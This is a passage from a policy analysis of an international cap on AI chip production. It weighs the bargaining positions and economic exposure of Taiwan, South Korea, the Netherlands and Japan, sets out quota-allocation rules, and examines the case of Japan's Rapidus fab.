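Forethought lists pressure on the superpowers to slow down as one benefit of stronger middle powers, so the plan is compatible with a cap in principle. But chips are what the middle powers have to bargain with. A government cannot easily promise to help the United States outpace China while also limiting the American chip supply. Since China makes some AI chips without the four states, a cap they imposed alone would hurt the United States far more than China, and Washington would probably treat it as siding with Beijing.

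Threatening to sell chips to China is also a poor way to get Washington to accept a cap. A government that wants access to AI can gain from selling to China if Washington refuses, but one that wants a cap because it fears superintelligence would be speeding up the race it hoped to slow. Washington would know that such a government had every reason not to go through with the sale. Taiwan would also be arming the state that claims it. The remaining option is to threaten to withhold chips from everyone, which is the middle-power coalition again and would bring retaliation.

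Brookings advises against using positions in the chip supply chain as leverage at all. Even a cautious joint effort by middle powers might lead Washington to put conditions on GPU licences or use security ties to discourage its members. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning partners that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it sent the letter, but a joint promise to limit chip output would surely count as such an initiative.

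Timing is another problem. Forethought warns that middle powers lose leverage the longer they wait, yet the plan delays the request for a pause until the United States is close to dominance. Anyone who wanted a cap would have to ask sooner, while American companies still depend on Taiwanese and Korean output, but Washington would then be less afraid of AI and keener to win.

The bargain makes much more sense once Washington and Beijing have already decided that they want a cap. Both would then need the four states to let inspectors into the fabs and pass laws that bind the companies. In return, the four could ask for compensation, security guarantees, a share of the remaining output or a seat on the council that sets the limit. The Netherlands and Japan could probably settle for money and market share. South Korea would want more, given what Lee has promised. Taiwan would have the hardest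 negotiation, because the promise it needs most is protection from China, one of the two powers asking for the cap.

### Where the four positions part

Any prediction that the four will follow a US–China deal, join a coalition of middle powers, refuse or bargain depends on answers to six disputed questions.

| Question | Follow a US–China deal | Join a coalition | Refuse | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
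| Does a cap cost these states money? | Yes, but exclusion costs more | Yes, but losing the AI race costs more | Yes, too much | Yes, so someone must pay |
| Can they refuse Washington? | Hardly, once Beijing agrees with it | Yes, if they act together | Yes, because it needs their chips | Only with another buyer |
| Would Beijing punish or reward them? | Reward them, as a party to the deal | Possibly punish them, until it joins | Take advantage of Taiwan's weaker shield | Reward them, as a rival customer |
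| Is any guarantee credible? | Yes, if the treaty holds | Yes, from fellow members | No | Only if they can enforce it |
| Do their governments have the power? | Yes, after new laws | Yes, after new laws | Doubtful | Yes, enough to redirect exports |
| Do they believe the danger is real? | Eventually, or they give in to pressure | Yes, already | No, or not soon | They fear American dominance more |

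If governments believed in the danger, they could set aside several of their other disagreements, but that would not make Beijing's promises to Taiwan any more trustworthy, so the question of guarantees would remain.

The cost is also uncertain, because a shortage might raise prices enough to offset part of the lost volume. As for legal power, Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that his government judges each export licence application on its merits under EU rules. That lets it block a particular sale, a much narrower power than setting how many machines ASML builds.

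China's reaction would depend heavily on who wrote the cap. A Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign organisations that help carry out other countries' extraterritorial laws, according to Sjoerdsma. ASML or TSMC could face these countermeasures for obeying a cap that Washington had imposed alone, but would be unlikely to face them for obeying one that Beijing had signed.

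## What each economy would lose

The four governments would be considering a cap during their chip industries' best year ever. TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, ASML and the Japanese tool makers have all reported record results or raised their forecasts since October. Making fewer chips might not reduce earnings, however, because a shortage raises prices. Whether a state gained or lost would depend on how buyers reacted, who received the extra revenue from higher prices, and whether its firms sell chips or the machines that make them.

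### What the boom brings in

South Korea has gained the most. SK Hynix's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion), up 328% from a year earlier, and its operating profit was 80% of sales, according to Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on sales of 147.1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). That was nearly all of the group's 107.4 trillion won operating profit, and its phone and appliance businesses lost money.

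Together the two companies made a profit of 190 trillion won from chips in three months, equal to about 7% of South Korea's GDP in 2025. AMRO's estimate that chips and their suppliers make up 7–8% of the economy is therefore probably based on older prices. If, for illustration, the government collected a fifth of those profits in tax, a year at this rate would bring in about 150 trillion won, compared with an original 2026 budget of about 728 trillion. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korean exports in 2025, before most of the price rise.

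Taiwan's boom is broader. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC's third-quarter sales rose 41% in a year to $46.7 billion, of which 58.7% was operating profit. High-performance computing brought in 68% of sales, but that category includes ordinary server and PC processors as well as AI chips, so it overstates how much of the business a cap would affect. In January TSMC told investors that AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 sales. The share has probably risen since, but a cap on only those chips would still leave most of TSMC's business unaffected.

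The rest of Taiwan's economy depends on AI as well. More than two-thirds of its exports in 2025 were electronic components, communications equipment and computers, including AI servers that companies such as Hon Hai assemble around Nvidia's chips. The economy grew by 8.76% in 2025 (Cedar News, *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth projection to 13.28% on strong AI demand*, 2026). The statistics office expects it to grow by 13.28% in 2026, the fastest since 1978, and by 6.51% in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research forecasts slightly less growth for 2026, 12.34%, and finds that AI-related suppliers have taken most of the gains (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026). Many Taiwanese voters may therefore have little to lose directly from a cap.

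The Netherlands has one large company at stake, ASML, which sold €11.7 billion of machines and services in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It expects sales of €44–45 billion for the year, about 36% more than in 2025 (金融界 2026, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望*). ASML is the most valuable listed company in Europe (APA 2026, *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal*), but Dutch GDP is about €1.2 trillion a year, and much of what goes into an ASML machine comes from abroad.

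Japan's earnings are spread over more companies. Tokyo Electron, the main maker of wafer-coating machines, expects its operating profit to rise by 87% to 1.17 trillion yen ($7.4 billion) in the year to March 2027 (Reuters, *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns*, 2026). Advantest, which makes machines that test finished chips, has raised its forecast for the same year twice, to sales of 1.863 trillion yen and an operating profit of 967 billion yen (日本時事新聞, *アドバンテスト、通期予想を再び上方修正 売上高1兆8630億円に 中間期は過去最高*, 2026). Quarterly sales at Kokusai Electric, a smaller toolmaker, rose by 35.5% to 88.6 billion yen (EconoTimes, *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales*, 2026).

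The wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are less exposed to a cap. They sell wafers for every kind of chip, and AI chips use only a small part of the world's wafers.

The table shows these profits as a share of each economy's GDP. The GDP figures are approximate and for 2025, so the shares are a little too high for 2026.

| State | Companies counted | Yearly profit at the latest rate | Share of GDP |
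|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung's chip division | 760 trillion won | 28% |
| Taiwan | TSMC | NT$3.5 trillion | 12% |
| Netherlands | ASML (net profit) | €20 billion | under 2% |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Advantest | 2.1 trillion yen | 0.3% |

A cap would eliminate at most part of this, and some of the profit comes from plants abroad. But it would matter far more to South Korea and Taiwan than to the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea's share is also the least secure of the four, because it comes mostly from a price rise within a single year.

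### The autumn fall in chip shares

Investors had begun to doubt the boom before any government mentioned a cap. TSMC's shares had risen more than 150% in the year to June (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%*, 2026). On 15 October the company announced a record profit, but Taiwan's main share index fell 3.41% that day (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, 2026). TSMC's own shares dropped in a wider sell-off of AI stocks (Deutscher, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*, 2026). Foreign investors had also been selling Taiwanese shares, and the Taiwan dollar lost 2% between July and 21 October (EconoTimes, *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output*, 2026).

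Share prices have fallen, but orders so far have not. Tokyo Electron published its forecast on 30 October, when investors were still nervous about the returns on AI, and Taiwan's statistics office raised its own forecast on 27 November. Investors worry that AI companies may not earn enough to keep buying.

A cap would probably reduce share prices more than income, because share prices include the growth that investors expect. If investors want a 10% return from a hypothetical company that earns 100 a year, and expect its profits to grow by 6% a year forever, the company is worth 100 ÷ (0.10 − 0.06), or 2,500. If growth stops, it is worth 100 ÷ 0.10, or 1,000, a fall of 60%, although it still earns as much as before. Many Taiwanese and South Korean households own shares in the affected companies directly or through pension funds, so a government that accepted a freeze would face angry savers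 long before its tax receipts changed.

The fall also suggests that a cap could become cheaper. If AI companies cut their orders on their own, a limit near today's output would cost the chip states nothing and might even reassure investors who feared a glut. A government that rejected a cap in October 2026 might well accept the same one in a slump.

### Why fewer chips need not mean less money

The elasticity of demand, written *e* here, measures how strongly buyers react to a change in price. If the price of chips rises 1%, buyers buy about 2% fewer when *e* is 2 and about 0.5% fewer when *e* is 0.5.

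If *e* is the same at every price, the quantity sold, Q, varies as P^(−e), where P is the price, so the price varies as Q^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so it varies as Q^(1−1/e). The next table shows how revenue changes under this formula if a cap cuts output to 70% of its earlier level.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Price multiplied by | Revenue multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 1.43 |
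| 1 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.77 |

When *e* is below 1, the industry earns more by selling less. When it is above 1, revenue falls, though by less than output.

Profit holds up better than revenue, because a fab that makes fewer chips spends less on materials and power. Suppose a chipmaker has sales of 100, costs of 20 that rise and fall with output, and fixed costs of 20, mainly for buildings and machines. Its profit is 60, a margin close to TSMC's. At 70% output its costs fall to 34, so it needs sales of only 94 to make the same profit. That happens if *e* is about 1.2. So a 30% cut could leave chipmakers' profits unchanged even if buyers were moderately sensitive to price.

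A freeze would be a cut relative to uncapped output, and the cut would deepen every year as demand grew. If demand at today's prices grew by 30% a year, uncapped output would reach 2.2 times its present level after three years. With *e* at 2, revenue under the freeze would then be 48% higher than today but a third lower than without one. A finance minister would see receipts rise, even though company shareholders would see sales fall well short of what they expected.

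Official growth figures would look worse than incomes, because real GDP values output at constant prices and so leaves out the gain from selling the same number of chips for more money. Taiwan's statistics office could report a slump in growth in a year when TSMC's profits rose, which might matter a great deal to a government facing an election.

### How price-sensitive buyers are

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *e* for AI chips. The memory market gives a rough idea, since it has just gone through a shortage. SK Hynix attributes its record sales to rising prices for its main products (杨, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*, 2026). Samsung's memory sales rose 427% in a year, and prices went up for every use, led by servers (박, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, 2026).

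The formula implies that when prices rise, *e* is below 1 if revenue grows by more than demand would have grown at the old prices. SK Hynix's revenue was 4.3 times its level a year earlier, and Samsung's memory revenue was 5.3 times. For *e* to reach 1, demand for memory at unchanged prices would have had to more than quadruple. Demand for AI hardware has grown fast, but hardly that fast, so *e* for memory was probably well below 1 over that year.

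The test has weaknesses. Both companies sold more of their expensive products, which raises revenue without a price rise, and some customers may have ordered extra for fear of shortages. More importantly, memory is only one part of an AI server. A data-centre owner who has already paid for the processors will pay very high prices for the memory they need. AI chips as a whole are the largest cost of a data centre, so buyers would react more strongly to their price than to the price of memory.

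An AI company with a fixed dollar budget for chips would have an elasticity of exactly 1, because it would spend the same amount at any price. Over several years *e* would most likely rise above 1 as buyers kept old chips running longer, wrote more efficient software or ordered from Chinese firms outside the cap. Investors might also stop funding AI companies if computing became too expensive, and the autumn sell-off shows how quickly their mood can change. A reasonable guess is that a cap would raise the industry's revenue for a year or two and reduce it later.

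### Who would keep the higher price

Those figures cover the whole industry. An American company such as Nvidia designs and sells the finished chip and pays TSMC, the memory makers and the packaging plants for their work. The chip states gain from a shortage only if part of the higher price reaches their firms.

Suppose an AI chip sells for $30,000, of which TSMC receives $5,000. If a cap cuts output to 70% of its previous level and *e* is 2, the price rises by about $5,900. TSMC's income from these chips falls by 30% if the designer keeps the whole increase and rises by 52% if TSMC gets it. TSMC breaks even if it gets about $2,100 of the increase, or a little over a third. The bargain between TSMC and its customers could therefore matter more to Taiwan's economy than the elasticity.

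TSMC has been cautious about its prices so far. C.C. Wei, its chairman, said in October that the gap between demand and supply was still very large, yet the company's gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) fell by 1.3 points to 66.4%, as 郑 reported. New production lines and costly foreign plants explain the fall, but a company that charged as much as customers would pay could easily have covered those costs. Memory makers, by contrast, pass a shortage on to customers almost at once, as SK Hynix's 80% operating margin shows.

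Whether South Korea would gain from a cap depends on what the cap counts. HBM is expensive today because it is scarce. If a treaty limited the number of finished AI chips, it would also hold demand for HBM below what the memory factories could make. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would then compete for fewer orders, and the price of HBM would fall. TSMC, which has almost no competitors for the main processor, could charge more. If the treaty limited HBM itself, HBM would be the scarce part and the extra money would go to the memory makers.

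Each government would therefore want inspectors to count the part that its own firms make. Washington would prefer to give the quota to the chip designers, because the extra revenue from higher prices would then stay in the United States.

Long-term contracts would also limit the gain. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam. If the contracts fix prices, the company could not charge much more for that memory when supply fell. It would also have promised customers more memory than the cap let it make, so the law imposing the cap would have to release it from those promises.

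### Why toolmakers lose most

ASML and Tokyo Electron would not benefit from a chip shortage, because they sell equipment for expanding chip production, which hardly anyone would need under a cap.

If the world's fabs have 100 units of capacity, capacity grows by 30% a year, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, fabs order 35 units of new tools a year, 30 for growth and 5 for replacement. A cap that froze capacity would leave only the 5 replacement units, cutting orders by 86% without reducing output. If capacity had been growing by only 10% a year, orders would still fall by 67%, from 15 units to 5.

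A cut would be worse still. If output had to drop to 70 units, fabs would have 30 units of machines they didn't need. With 5 units wearing out each year, they could go about six years without replacing a machine.

Toolmakers would keep some of their orders because their tools also make phone, car and laptop chips, which a cap would leave alone. If half of all new tools went to AI production, the freeze would cut total orders by 43%. But AI and ordinary chip production share many machines, so if AI output were cut rather than frozen, chipmakers could move idle tools from AI lines to ordinary ones and put off buying new tools there too.

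The other is servicing. ASML earns money from maintaining and upgrading machines it has already sold, which brought in about a quarter of its €7.5 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML 2025). If servicing makes up €26 of every €100 in sales and new machines make up €74, an 86% fall in sales of new machines would leave €37, a 63% drop in total sales. If only half the machines were for AI, total sales would drop by about 32%. On this year's expected sales, that is a loss of €14–28 billion a year.

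Some of ASML's servicing income would also be at risk. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that upgrades to installed machines had been surprisingly strong, according to APA. Customers buy upgrades largely to get more wafers out of the same machine, and fabs that had reached their quota would have little use for the extra output. Repairs and spare parts would continue as long as the fabs ran.

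A freeze agreed in 2028 would hit ASML and its suppliers just after they had paid for new factories. ASML planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, as Gore-Langton reported. Together, the two increases would let it build about 70% more machines than now. Even that would not meet what customers say they want, according to Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). Some customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

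The chipmakers would save part of what the toolmakers lost. In January TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026. It has since raised that to $60–64 billion (张, *台积电法说会*), more than a third of its expected sales. Under a freeze it could spend a small fraction of that and pay the rest to shareholders, or to the government in tax. The money Taiwan now spends on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would stay in Taiwan.

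A cap would hurt some Japanese firms more than others. Tokyo Electron would lose orders much as ASML would. Advantest might do slightly better, because chip designs change every year and new designs can need new testers even if the number of chips stays the same. But if the treaty also restricted research into faster AI chips, as MIRI's draft does, Advantest would lose that demand too. Fabs use up photoresist and wafers as they make chips, so sales of these materials would follow output. A freeze would only stop those sales from growing, and a 30% cut in AI chips would remove 30% of the small share that comes from AI chips.

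### A freeze, a cut and a full stop

The Netherlands would lose the most from a freeze at today's output. ASML could lose between a third and two-thirds of its sales within a year or two, while TSMC and SK Hynix would keep all of theirs. ASML's lost sales would equal about 1–2% of Dutch GDP, or less after subtracting imported parts, so the country could bear the loss. The region around Eindhoven, where ASML and many of its suppliers are based, would suffer much more. Japan's toolmakers would lose sales in the same way, but they are a tiny part of a far larger economy.

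Under a freeze, Taiwan and South Korea would keep their present income but lose their planned expansion. TSMC is preparing to build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years, according to 张, and investment is one of the two drivers of the official growth forecast. Construction companies and their workers would be affected first. The effect on GDP would be smaller than the lost investment, because much of a fab's cost is imported machinery.

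With a cut of around 30%, South Korea probably has the most to lose, because its profits depend on a shortage that the cut could end. AI demand has raised the price of every kind of memory, including the kind in phones and laptops. If the cut reduced HBM sales, SK Hynix and Samsung would move production lines to ordinary memory and push its price down. A cap that counted HBM and gave South Korean firms a large quota could instead leave them richer than before. Taiwan would lose less than South Korea from a cut if TSMC used its near-monopoly to raise prices. The toolmakers would have almost no new AI orders for years.

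A full stop would be disastrous for both Taiwan and South Korea, because high prices would not help if there were nothing to sell. A year ago, SK Hynix made a quarterly profit of about 11 trillion won and the whole Samsung group about 12 trillion. If a stop only returned their profits to those levels, SK Hynix would lose 86% and Samsung 89%. That would remove income worth roughly a quarter of South Korea's 2025 GDP, a bigger loss than any other state would face. The loss might be larger, since AI demand was already supporting prices in 2025.

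Taiwan's loss would be smaller in money but harder to repair. If only AI accelerators stopped, TSMC might lose a fifth or more of its sales. If the ban covered everything TSMC counts as high-performance computing, it would lose 68%, and phone chips could not fill its newest fabs. Server assemblers and packaging plants would lose their work at the same time. South Korea would return to its 2025 economy, with a memory industry that has survived many busts. Taiwan has built its economy around advanced chips for decades and has no comparable industry to fall back on.

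## How a capped output would be divided, and Japan's plan for Rapidus

How much each economy lost would also depend on how a cap on world output was divided into limits for each fab, so a government might accept one division of the cap and reject another. The division matters most to Japan, which has committed 2.6 trillion yen of public money to Rapidus, a chipmaker that has not yet begun commercial production.

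### Ways of sharing a cap

Negotiators would probably start from past output, letting each fab keep the share of world production it had in some base year. The Montreal Protocol similarly set each country's limits on ozone-depleting substances as a percentage of its 1986 production. This method is simple and needs only production records, but a company that made nothing in the base year would get no share. It also gives everyone who expects a cap a reason to produce as much as possible before the base year ends.

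Sharing by installed capacity would count what fabs could make, which would help companies with idle lines or new plants and reward building for its own sake. According to press reports collected in an April 2026 briefing by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), TSMC may build three more two-nanometre fabs in southern Taiwan, able to process 45,000–60,000 wafers a month. Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, may grow from 20,000 wafers a month to more than 50,000. If a treaty promised quotas for capacity, these companies would hurry to finish, and the negotiations could set off the expansion the cap was meant to prevent. Inspectors would also have to decide how much of a fab's capacity counts, because the same machines can make phone chips.

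A treaty could instead set aside part of the cap for newcomers, as the European Union's carbon market does for new plants. Existing producers would then take a deeper cut.

The last option is to auction permits, which needs no base year but could take most of the chipmakers' profits. Suppose TSMC receives $5,000 for making an AI chip's processor and spends $1,000 of that on materials and power. Once a cap had idled some of its lines, TSMC would gain from buying a permit for one more processor at any price below $4,000, since it has to pay for its buildings and machines anyway. If rivals could make the same processor, the bidding would push the price towards $4,000. TSMC has few such rivals, so permit prices might stay low in an auction among fabs, but Nvidia and Google would bid much more if the rules let chip designers take part. Taiwan could keep the money by auctioning its own national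 quota. If the Executive Council in MIRI's draft ran the auction, the money would go to a body that Washington and Beijing control.

### The same cap under four rules

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The world makes 100 units of AI processors a year. TSMC makes 75 in Taiwan and 10 abroad, Samsung makes 10, Intel makes 5 and Rapidus makes none. Governments agree to cap annual output at 80 units.

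With equal cuts, each producer keeps 80% of its past output. If the treaty exempts TSMC's fabs abroad, they keep their 10 units and the other producers, which used to make 90, share 70, so each keeps about 78%. Reserving 8 units for newcomers leaves 72 for the existing producers, so each keeps 72%. Under the capacity rule, if the five producers could make 80, 15, 15, 10 and 5 units, 125 in total, each gets a quota of 64% of its capacity.

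| Rule | TSMC in Taiwan | TSMC abroad | Samsung | Intel | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 75 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Equal cuts | 60 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| TSMC's fabs abroad spared | 58.3 | 10 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Reserve of 8 for newcomers | 54 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Installed capacity | 51.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Taiwan's fabs would lose 15 units under equal cuts. With the reserve they would lose 21, more than the whole 20-unit reduction in world output. Under the capacity rule, Intel's quota of 6.4 would exceed its present output even though the world was making fewer chips, and Intel would have to find customers for the difference or leave it unused.

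The treaty would have to divide HBM output separately from processor output. South Korea is the leading producer of HBM but a challenger in processors, so its government would probably want memory quotas based on past output and processor quotas based on capacity.

### Whose chips they are

Taiwan's share of the total also depends on whether a chip that TSMC makes in Arizona counts as Taiwanese or American.

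| Rule | Taiwan's share, by location of the fab | Taiwan's share, by owner of the fab |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 75% | 85% |
| Equal cuts | 75% | 85% |
| TSMC's fabs abroad spared | 72.9% | 85.4% |
| Reserve of 8 for newcomers | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| Installed capacity | 64% | 76% |

Sparing the fabs abroad makes Taiwan look slightly better off if output is counted by who owns the fab, and worse off if it is counted by where the chips are made. TSMC's shareholders would care about ownership, but only the chips made on the island matter for the silicon shield.

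Counting output by owner would give Taiwan a larger quota than counting by location, but could leave it with less production at home. With equal cuts, Taiwan's quota by owner would be 68 units, which TSMC could fill anywhere. Under the threat of American tariffs, the company might move 12 more units to Arizona and leave 48 in Taiwan. Counting by location would give Taiwan only 60 units, but TSMC could not move any of them abroad, so a government worried about invasion should prefer the smaller quota.

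A third way to count, which some people in Washington already use, is to credit chips to the country of the company that designed them. Feith (2026), a former Trump official, told a Senate committee in June in *AI and the American Dream* that "U.S. production" of AI chips would reach about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 (the B300 is an Nvidia chip), against 62,000–160,000 for Huawei. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, so the estimate apparently counts them by designer. Feith was comparing America with China and did not discuss quotas, but a treaty that counted this way would give nearly all the permits to Nvidia, Google and other American designers, and Taiwan would have no quota of its own.

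### What Washington would want to protect

The United States has an interest in several of these fabs, and they would benefit from different rules.

TSMC's Arizona site gives it a reason to protect its fabs abroad from cuts. In January, TSMC bought about 900 more acres there at auction, nearly doubling the 1,100 it already had, according to METI's briefing. It has not made clear which chips it will make on the new land. Trump wants half of all chipmaking to be in the United States, and a quota that cut Arizona's output by the same percentage as Taiwan's would make that goal much harder to reach.

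Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, gives Washington a second foreign chipmaker on American soil. According to METI's briefing, Samsung's contract to make chips for Tesla is worth about $16.5 billion and runs until 2033. Elon Musk plans to have Tesla's AI6 chips made at Taylor. A cap on AI chips might not cover them if they went into cars and robots, so Washington could protect the plant by defining an AI chip narrowly. Samsung will install machines according to the orders it wins, and a cap that covered its customers' chips would give it a reason to stop installing them early.

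American negotiators would be setting a quota for Intel, which their own government partly owns. In August 2025 Washington took a stake of just under 10%, paid for mostly with subsidies it had already promised. Intel has struggled for years to win outside customers for its most advanced processes, so it would do badly if quotas were based on past output and well if they were based on capacity. In the example, if Washington insisted on sparing Intel as well as TSMC's fabs abroad, Taiwan's fabs would be left with 57.4 units and Samsung with 7.6.

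Nvidia and the other chip designers would favor production in Taiwan, because they want the best chips their permits allow, and for now those are mostly made there. Washington would have to choose between its fabs and its chip designers, which gives Taiwan some room to bargain.

TSMC's fabs in Japan matter less for now. The first, in Kumamoto, makes older chips for cars and cameras, which a cap on AI chips would hardly affect. TSMC has told the Japanese government that a second plant there will make three-nanometre chips, which are advanced enough for AI. If it does, Japan, like the United States, would want a cap to spare TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan.

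### What Rapidus is for

Toyota, Sony, NTT, SoftBank and four other Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). The company plans to make two-nanometre chips, the most advanced now in mass production, at Chitose in Hokkaido, and is working with IBM on the process. Japan makes no leading-edge chips, and the government wants a domestic source in case China moves against Taiwan.

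The public money is large even by the standards of this industry. The state had given Rapidus 2.6 trillion yen (about $16 billion) by June, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is more than Tokyo Electron and Advantest together expect to earn in operating profit this year. Most of it pays for research, and 250 billion yen bought shares. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts the company's total capital at 424.95 billion yen, so the state has supplied about 59% of it. In October the government planned to add another 400 billion yen between fiscal 2027 and 2029, according to DIGITIMES. (Japan's fiscal years start in April.)

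This covers only part of the cost. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a summary of the company's official plan, projects more than 7 trillion yen of investment in two-nanometre chips and the generation after them. Rapidus hopes to raise 1 trillion yen from private shareholders and borrow more than 2 trillion with the help of state guarantees. So far, 32 private investors have put in 167.6 billion yen in this year's funding round, which is more than the 130 billion the company had expected but a small part of what it needs.

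Tokyo also has unusual control over Rapidus. Its "golden share" lets it veto important decisions, and if the company gets into serious trouble, it can convert its non-voting shares to gain more than two-thirds of the votes. In February Takaichi called Rapidus a national project that had to succeed for the national interest. She was celebrating an investment round, not discussing quotas, but she would find it hard to explain a treaty that gave Rapidus nothing.

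### Customers and technical progress

Rapidus still has to find buyers. By April it was talking to more than 60 companies and had given rough prices to about ten, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, told reporters that most are foreign companies working on AI, high-performance computing or robotics. In July it had no customer committed to buying in volume (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026). TrendForce cites a Japanese report that Fujitsu intends to have Rapidus make an AI chip for its servers, but that chip would use the 1.4-nanometre process, which Rapidus does not expect to run in volume until about 2029.

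In October Rapidus announced 17 partners that would help customers design chips. An investor quoted in *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) said the main question was still "who will actually fill the fab". An executive at a company that buys from TSMC said that if a move to Rapidus failed, "we couldn't go back to TSMC". Koike thinks the market has room for another leading-edge manufacturer, and an analyst at the research firm Omdia sees plenty of buyers that TSMC treats as low priority.

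The technology has also fallen behind schedule. In July 2025 Rapidus showed its first two-nanometre prototype without disclosing how many chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). That December it gave early customers a trial version of its design kit, the file of rules that chip designers need. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, reported on 21 November that Rapidus was having trouble with SRAM, the fast memory cells inside a processor.

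On 3 December Rapidus postponed its high-performance chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later. Simpler chips for cars and robots should still enter production between October 2027 and March 2028. The company blames the delay on customers who keep asking for more. The Global Times, citing Nikkei, adds that the memory cells are well behind and that Rapidus has not yet mastered the techniques for stable mass production. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with little sympathy for Japan's plans, but Rapidus has confirmed the delay.

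### Why a base year would end it

The delay has weakened Japan's position in any talks about quotas. Rapidus will almost certainly make no AI chips for sale before April 2028, so any base year up to 2027 would give it a quota of zero. Averaging output over several years would hardly help. If the treaty used the average for 2027–2029 and Rapidus made nothing in the first two years and 3 units in the third, its base would be 1 unit.

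Rapidus could keep its fab open at first under a zero quota, because chips for cars and robots would fall outside the cap. But its official plan relies on designers of AI data-centre chips as its first customers, with cars and robots to follow. Without those first customers, Rapidus would have little chance of filling 25,000 wafers a month, which DIGITIMES reports as its target a year after launch. Few private lenders would then lend it 2 trillion yen, and Japanese taxpayers would have to cover any loans the state had already guaranteed. Rapidus would have to abandon its plan to make money by fiscal 2031 and list on the stock market.

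Even the reserve in the example would support only a small part of Rapidus's business. If today's AI output is the 6.89 million chips in Feith's testimony, a reserve of 8% would be about 550,000 chips. Making them would take some 3,000 wafers a month, assuming each chip needs two large pieces of silicon and a wafer yields 30 working pieces. That is half of the 6,000 wafers Rapidus plans to process at launch and an eighth of its later target. If the cap counted computing power, Rapidus would need even fewer wafers, because two-nanometre chips do more computing per square millimetre.

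On the other hand, a guaranteed quota might solve Rapidus's problem of finding customers. If a cap kept TSMC from meeting demand, chip designers would have to use other manufacturers, and some would surely accept a less proven process. Rapidus itself estimates that the supply of two-nanometre chips will fall 10–30% short of demand in 2030, and a cap would widen the gap. Rapidus could therefore be worth more with a small quota than it is now with no limit on its output.

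### What Japan might ask for instead

The Japanese government has not said publicly what it would want from an output cap. Its most obvious request would be an allowance for plants already under construction. The Montreal Protocol set a precedent by letting countries add the output of factories they had started or contracted for before September 1987 to the 1986 figures used to set their limits, as long as the plants were finished by the end of 1990. The clause was written with the Soviet Union in mind. The protocol resembles a chip cap more closely than most treaties do because it limited production. But chemical companies could switch to substitutes, whereas Rapidus has no other product that would pay for its fab.

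A general reserve would be less useful to Japan, because other countries would apply for it too. If Rapidus split the 8 units equally with two other newcomers, it would get fewer than 3. Japan would therefore want the treaty to name Rapidus, or to limit the reserve to fabs that had begun trial production by a certain date.

Existing producers would object, as would Scher, Barnett and others who want chipmaking kept in a few places so that inspectors can track it. Japan could reply that it is a close American ally and that Rapidus has one fab in one town. Rapidus processes wafers individually and records data on each step, so its output might be easier to check than an older plant's. Japan would also have some support from the Netherlands, since ASML would sell machines to a new fab.

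Japan could also ask for a narrow definition of an AI chip. METI's April briefing already puts more weight on chips for robots, cars and factories, and the part of Rapidus's plan still on schedule targets the same products. The other parties would worry about a broad exemption if companies could link many exempt chips to train a model, so the treaty would probably need a performance limit.

Another possibility is for Japan to take a quota and rent it to TSMC until Rapidus was ready. If a permit is worth at most $4,000, as in the auction illustration, 550,000 permits could bring in up to $2.2 billion a year, or about 350 billion yen. That annual sum is nearly as much as all the new support the government plans to spread over three years. TSMC would certainly try to pay less. Renting out the quota would also be an odd result for a project meant to make chips in Japan.

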